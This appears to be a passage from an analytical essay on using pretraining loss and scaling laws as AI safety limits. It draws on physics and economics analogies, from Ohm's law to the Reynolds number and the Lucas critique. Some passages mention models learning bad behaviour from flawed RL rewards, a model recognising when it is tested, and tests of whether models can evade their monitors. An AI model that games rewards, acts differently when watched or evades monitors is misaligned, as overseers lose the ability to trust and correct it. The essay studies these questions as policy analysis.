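Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that RL can raise ability while leaving loss unchanged. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

The second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or formatting the training text differently from the test text. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making it worse, whereas it would have to weaken its product or lie about it to lower its ECI score. In Ivanov's extreme case, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has an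 infinite loss on any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable. Davidmanheim thinks that most other measures would be even easier to game, though he accepts that sabotaging the loss on a known dataset would be simple.

Kaplan's third concern is that a cap would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more RL, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can teach a model bad behaviour. As evidence, Kaplan gives scores from an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

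This is weak support for the concern. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test. More importantly, the audit compared models of different sizes after similar training, whereas a cap would create a choice between a small model given a great deal of RL and a large model given less. Kaplan also concedes that stronger pretrained models may be harder to monitor through their chain of thought, but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

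Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and base the limits on other measurements. The ones Faisal lists are a capability score taken after all training (such as the ECI), direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within each company would check the results, including those for models the public cannot use.

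This approach needs less extrapolation from compute or loss because it measures the finished model. It still assumes that results on benchmarks and monitoring tests carry over to actual use, and that the ECI can rank models that solve nearly all of its tasks. A developer also learns a model's ECI score only after paying for the whole training run, and by then staff may want to use the model. Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model then available to the public.

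For this reason Kaplan also points to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. The wait requires no forecast of the model's loss or score, but it works only if evaluators can find a dangerous ability in that time, which may become harder as the tasks needed to test a model grow longer.

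## Is the comparison with Ohm's and Hooke's laws sound?

Anyone who sets a safety limit in terms of compute or loss relies on a fitted curve, as engineers rely on the fitted laws for springs and wires. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list scaling laws alongside the laws of Hooke, Ohm, Boyle and Kepler as simple empirical laws that people found before they could explain them. They point out that physicists teach these laws together with their limits, and they want the same for deep learning.

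### The case for the comparison

Ohm published his law in 1827, and telegraph engineers used it before Drude proposed a mechanism for it in 1900. AI research may be at a similar stage. The forum post *Is AI Physical?* says the field is in an empirical phase and cites scaling laws as evidence.

Both kinds of law also have constants that depend on the material. Copper and steel have different resistivities, and *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) argues that the structure of the data similarly determines the scaling law. One can easily make artificial datasets with other statistical structures that give very different curves. Researchers have also added terms to the Chinchilla formula to account for repeated text, as van der Waals added terms to the ideal gas law.

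The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that scaling laws are "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". The same is true of Ohm's law, so this doesn't count against the comparison.

A more serious difference is that a wire's material changes only a constant multiplier, the resistivity, whereas the data and the network can change a scaling law's exponent. Resistance is proportional to length in every ordinary metal, so an engineer who overestimates the resistivity by 10% overestimates the resistance by 10%, whether the wire is one metre long or a thousand. If a scaling law's true exponent is 10% lower than a fitted value of 0.34, the loss above the floor is 8% higher than predicted for a model ten times as large, and 37% higher for one 10,000 times as large.

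There is also no accepted mechanism for predicting where the curve will bend. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. Cagnetta and colleagues have calculated data exponents for two small collections of text, but Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet reliably predict exponents across realistic settings. The lack of a mechanism can be excused only for limits that somebody has already crossed. Physicists used the critical temperatures of superconductors for decades without one, which is the best argument that a mechanism is unnecessary, but they had measured those temperatures by cooling each metal past them.

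### Which changes can a scaling law withstand?

The philosopher James Woodward offers a way to compare laws without first settling what counts as a law of nature. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he asks whether a relation between X and Y is invariant, meaning that it would still hold if someone intervened on X. An intervention changes X in such a way that Y can change only as a result. Heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, so the gas law is invariant under that intervention. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but this relation isn't invariant under any intervention on the needle. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, because air pressure drives both the barometer reading and the weather.

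Scaling laws pass this test. Developers choose the number of parameters and the amount of text, train the model, and find roughly the loss they predicted. The Titius–Bode rule was never tested this way, since nobody could move a planet to another place in the sequence. Trends by release date fail the test, because delaying a finished model's release by a year doesn't change its loss.

Woodward's idea of an intervention also clarifies one of the errors in the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Because of the long warm-up, changing a model's size also changed how well its training was tuned, so the change was not a clean intervention on size.

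Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward illustrates this with a 1944 example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, a driver could measure exactly how a car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. The relation would be good enough for driving that car on that road, but it would no longer hold on a hill, in a headwind or after a change to the engine. The laws of thermodynamics would still hold in all of these cases.

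Woodward also discusses Hooke's law, which he considers fairly fragile. It fails if the spring is stretched too far, but also if the spring is strongly heated, cut, or extended even slightly in a way that deforms it. The list of possible disturbances is long and has no simple description. By contrast, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism hold within their range regardless of how the values of their variables were produced.

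A scaling law resembles the spring in this respect. A developer can reach 10²² FLOP with more parameters, more text or more passes over the same text, and the loss will differ. The evidence so far suggests that scaling laws withstand some changes to training much better than others:

| Change to training | What happens to the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| More tokens per parameter | loss above the floor follows a nearly parallel line |
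| Many passes over the same text | the formula needs a new term |
| Much stronger weight decay when text is scarce | the exponent and the floor both change |
| Transformer instead of LSTM | the exponent appears to change |
| RL after pretraining | pretraining loss is unaffected, but its relation to ability changes |

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, looked for a general rule about changes to the data. They distinguished transformations that can be undone, such as re-encoding every token, from those that destroy information, such as merging similar tokens. They call the share of useful information that survives ρ, and propose

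L = A/N^a + (B/D^b) ρ^(−v) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^u

where v, κ and u are fitted constants. If ρ is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. If ρ is lower, a model needs more data to reach a given loss, and the floor rises by an amount that no quantity of data can remove. In experiments with text, images and speech, reversible changes left the curves nearly the same. Data exponents carried over from one kind of transformation to another with an error of up to 3%.

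The rule can't hold for every reversible change to the data, though Han and colleagues offer a proof that it does. Encrypting text with a strong cipher is reversible and preserves all the information, but a language model trained on the encrypted text would learn almost nothing. The proof concerns what an ideal learner could extract from the data, while scaling laws describe how real networks perform. The experiments, which use four to six model sizes in each fit, support the rule for mild re-encodings.

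In *What Is a Mechanism?*, Woodward (2002) adds the requirement that it should be possible to change one part of a mechanism without changing how the others behave. For a block sliding down a slope, greasing the surface reduces friction without changing the pull of gravity. The Chinchilla formula suggests a similar separation, with one term for model size and another for data. But repeated text hurts larger models more, so the two terms are less like separate parts than they appear in the formula.

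### Compute as an abstraction

Lu thinks that scaling laws apply so widely because the compute in them is abstract, measured by what a standard version of the model would need. Lu calls this "logical compute" and relates it to energy:

energy = logical compute / efficiency

Ohm similarly used a "reduced length" to convert wires of different metals and thicknesses into equivalent lengths of one standard wire, so that a single law could cover them all.

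An experimenter can measure a wire's resistance with one battery and use it to predict the current from another. Logical compute needs a comparable independent check. Lu writes that an optimisation that preserves the standard model's loss lets researchers follow the same curve with fewer resources. If researchers count only the optimisations that preserve the loss, the law will appear to hold for every method. To test Lu's reading, they would have to calculate a new design's logical compute before training it, and treat a wrong prediction as evidence against the law.

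### When people respond to the curve

People respond to forecasts, whereas publishing Ohm's law has no effect on electrons. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that people's responses undermined the standard way of judging economic policies.

His best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose that sellers produce more when the price of their own product rises, but can't immediately tell such a rise from a general rise in prices. Output then exceeds its normal level only when inflation is higher than they expected:

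output gap = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

If k is 0.5 and expected inflation is 2% (both invented figures), past data will lie on a line on which 4% inflation goes with output 1% above normal. A government that extends the line will conclude that steady inflation of 6% would keep output 2% above normal. But once sellers expect 6%, output returns to normal. The line described the past data accurately, but the policy based on it moved the line. In Lucas's model, k also falls if policy makes the general price level more erratic, because sellers learn to pay less attention to price changes.

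Lucas accepted that economic models forecast well over short periods, because forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence about the effects of a new policy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that a policy may invalidate the empirical basis of the model. Similarly, if developers refit their curve at each step in a series of increasingly large models, their record supports a forecast for the next step with the same recipe, but is weak evidence of what would happen under a cap on compute.

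The best reply is that nothing in a training run corresponds to the sellers in Lucas's model. Text does not become harder to predict because a developer has fitted a curve. Lucas's argument therefore applies to the developers, who choose the next recipe, but not to training with a fixed recipe and fixed data.

Researchers can keep a trend going by repairing runs that miss the curve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) lists debugging among the uses of scaling laws. These repairs make the published curve smoother than it would otherwise be.

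Their response can also mislead people who measure progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that capability is the quality of algorithms, A, times training compute, T. Economists can then calculate A by dividing capability by compute. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

so that good algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Let A be 1,000 throughout. With T at 10, capability is 100, and with T at 100 it is 10,000. Dividing by T gives 10 and then 100, so the usual method reports a tenfold improvement in algorithms that never changed. If compute then stopped at 100, better algorithms would add nothing.

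But developers may have invented algorithms that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were capped, they would have reason to look for methods that work well with less. Past progress, made while compute was growing rapidly, could then be a poor guide to progress under a cap, just as the old inflation data were a poor guide under a new policy.

### Loss is not what users pay for

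In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Bruce Rushing and Javier Gomez-Lavin distinguish two versions of the claim that scale brings intelligence. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law in compute. An experiment could refute it, but they find it uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. The strong version is that lower loss does bring new abilities. They argue that no experiment can refute this version as it stands, because it doesn't include a prediction of which abilities will appear or when.

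Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are too dismissive of the weak version. Errors in the 2020 law led developers to make an expensive mistake, building models that were too large for their training text. As for the strong version, OpenAI registered a forecast of GPT-4's programming score before training ended, which is close to the preregistration that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend. Their criticism applies much better to forecasts that don't name the abilities they predict, such as Pachocki's.

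They also question whether tests made for people measure the same thing in a model. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is some evidence that the tests measure a shared ability. Without a similar pattern in models, a model's IQ score means little. They add that the lack of a proven test does not show that models lack intelligence, since things were hot and cold before anyone had a thermometer.

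Ohm's law, like a scaling law, doesn't predict what most customers want. It predicts the current through a lamp, but they want light. Lamp makers used another fitted law for that, in which a filament's light grows roughly as the 3.4th power of the voltage, so 10% more voltage gives about 38% more light. They could test that law on thousands of lamps near their normal voltage. The relation between a model's loss and its usefulness has been tested much less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-4.5 improved in line with scaling laws, but OpenAI discontinued it.

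### One run at the far end

Simon and colleagues point out that deep learning is unusually easy to study because researchers can record every parameter and repeat an experiment exactly, which few other sciences allow. This is true of small runs, and researchers found the errors in the 2020 law by repeating such runs. But frontier runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers rarely repeat them or publish the details.

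Training at a given scale does become cheaper with time. The largest Llama 3 model used 64 times as much compute as Chinchilla, so a developer with that budget could have repeated Chinchilla's run dozens of times. But the next decision always depends on the large-scale end of the curve, which has the fewest runs.

Engineers also build bridges that are too expensive to test to destruction. They can do this because a small bar and a large beam of the same steel yield at about the same stress, so breaking the bar shows when the beam would fail. Stress is force divided by area, so a small sample can reach any stress. But a run of 10²⁰ FLOP can't reproduce a change that appears at 10²⁶ unless some other variable controls the change and small runs can reach it too.

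### Friction in pipes

Fluid flow has such a variable. When water moves slowly through a pipe it flows in smooth layers, and when it moves fast it breaks into eddies. Osborne Reynolds showed in 1883, by watching a thread of dye in glass tubes, that the change depends on one combination of quantities:

Re = speed × diameter × density / viscosity

The Reynolds number compares a fluid's inertia, which feeds eddies, with its viscosity, which damps them. The units cancel, so it applies equally to water, oil and air. Water moving at 5 metres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 100,000. Oil moving at the same speed through a pipeline one metre wide has the same Reynolds number if its viscosity relative to its density is 50 times that of water. If both pipes are smooth, an engineer can measure friction in the small one and apply the result to the large one.

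The friction factor, which determines how much pressure the fluid loses along the pipe, is 64/Re in smooth flow. For eddying flow in smooth pipes, Heinrich Blasius fitted a power law in 1913, 0.316/Re^0.25, which works up to a Reynolds number of about 100,000:

| Reynolds number | 64/Re | Blasius's power law | Actual friction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| 100,000 | 0.00064 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
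| 10,000,000 | 0.0000064 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 |

Extending the smooth-flow law to a Reynolds number of 100,000 underestimates friction by a factor of 28. Blasius's law, at 100 times the top of its range, underestimates friction by only about 30%, and it does so even though the flow has undergone no further sudden change. The error in Blasius's law may be the better comparison for scaling laws, because a power law can fit well over a limited range and still only approximate a curve of another shape.

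Even the Reynolds number does not perfectly predict when smooth flow will break down. Eddies die out below about 2,000 and can persist above that, but experimenters have kept the flow smooth up to about 100,000 by removing nearly all disturbances. In rough pipes, engineers also need to know the height of the bumps relative to the pipe's diameter.

### Does AI have a Reynolds number?

The number of passes over the training text is an obvious candidate, since it has no units and small runs can reach any value. But it is not enough by itself, because larger datasets seem to tolerate more passes. The overfitting term of Lovelace and colleagues suggests a better combination, repeats × parameters / unique tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 140 billion tokens ten times makes 9 repeats after the first pass, so its value is 9 × 0.5, or 4.5. A model with 70 million parameters that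 reads 140 million tokens ten times has the same value and takes a millionth of the compute. If the simplest version of their law is right, both incur the same penalty, so it can be measured in the small run before the large one is trained. But in another study, much stronger weight decay removed the damage from repetition, so the critical value depends on the training recipe, much as friction in a pipe depends on the pipe's roughness.

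Tokens per parameter is another quantity that might have a critical value. Simon and colleagues note that theories often increase data and model size together at a fixed ratio, because the result depends on that ratio. In practice, different problems occur at different ratios, from a poor fit at very low values to harder fine-tuning at very high ones, so there is no single critical value.

The clearest example concerns the training process rather than the final loss. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½hx², where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. With h at 50 and η at 0.03, each step halves the distance and changes its sign. With η at 0.05, each step makes the distance 1.5 times as large. The distance shrinks only when ηh is below 2. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which the sharpest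 curvature of three different networks rose during training to about 2/η and then stayed near that value.

Like the Reynolds number, ηh has an underlying mechanism and a critical value that researchers can calculate beforehand. Above that value training oscillates, but the oscillations do not ruin the run because they push the network towards flatter regions. Researchers also cannot use the critical value to predict where the curve of loss against compute will bend.

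Simon and colleagues also compare two styles of learning with the two ways in which steel deforms. If a network's output is scaled up, its internal features barely change during training and it behaves almost linearly, like a spring under a small load. If the output is scaled down, the features reorganise, as the structure of steel does when it yields. By this comparison, developers generally work past the yield point, because they want networks to learn new features, whereas engineers keep steel below it.

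Theories of the loss curve itself suggest ratios such as the number of training examples per hidden feature in the data. These would be true counterparts of the Reynolds number, but nobody has counted the features in web text.

### Moore's law after Dennard scaling

Computer chips are a closer comparison than springs for trends by release date. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. Moore's law has no physical mechanism of its own, but in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues explained why smaller transistors were also better. If engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each switches 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power, so the chip becomes faster without getting hotter.

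This stopped working around 2005. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and lowering their switching voltage by 60 to 100 millivolts increases the leakage about tenfold, so engineers could no longer reduce the supply voltage in step with the size. At a fixed voltage, the same shrinkage would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre.

Processor speeds rose from about 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3 gigahertz in 2002. At that rate they would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2014, but most were still near 4 gigahertz. Transistor counts kept rising because manufacturers changed the shape of the transistor and put several processors on each chip. Manufacturers had also organised their research around industry roadmaps based on the trend, so the forecast was partly self-fulfilling. The number of transistors showed no break in the trend, even though programmers could no longer expect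 the same program to run much faster on next year's chip.

Lu uses a pace like Moore's to estimate progress in AI. If a developer has a fixed amount of energy each year and efficiency doubles every two years, the logical compute available grows about 90-fold in ten years. With Lu's exponent of 0.063, the loss above the floor then falls by 25%. With the exponent of about 0.15 implied by the published Chinchilla fit, it falls by half. If efficiency stopped improving, the loss would fall by 14% and 31% instead. The pace of progress therefore depends on engineers finding new sources of efficiency, as chip makers had to do after 2005.
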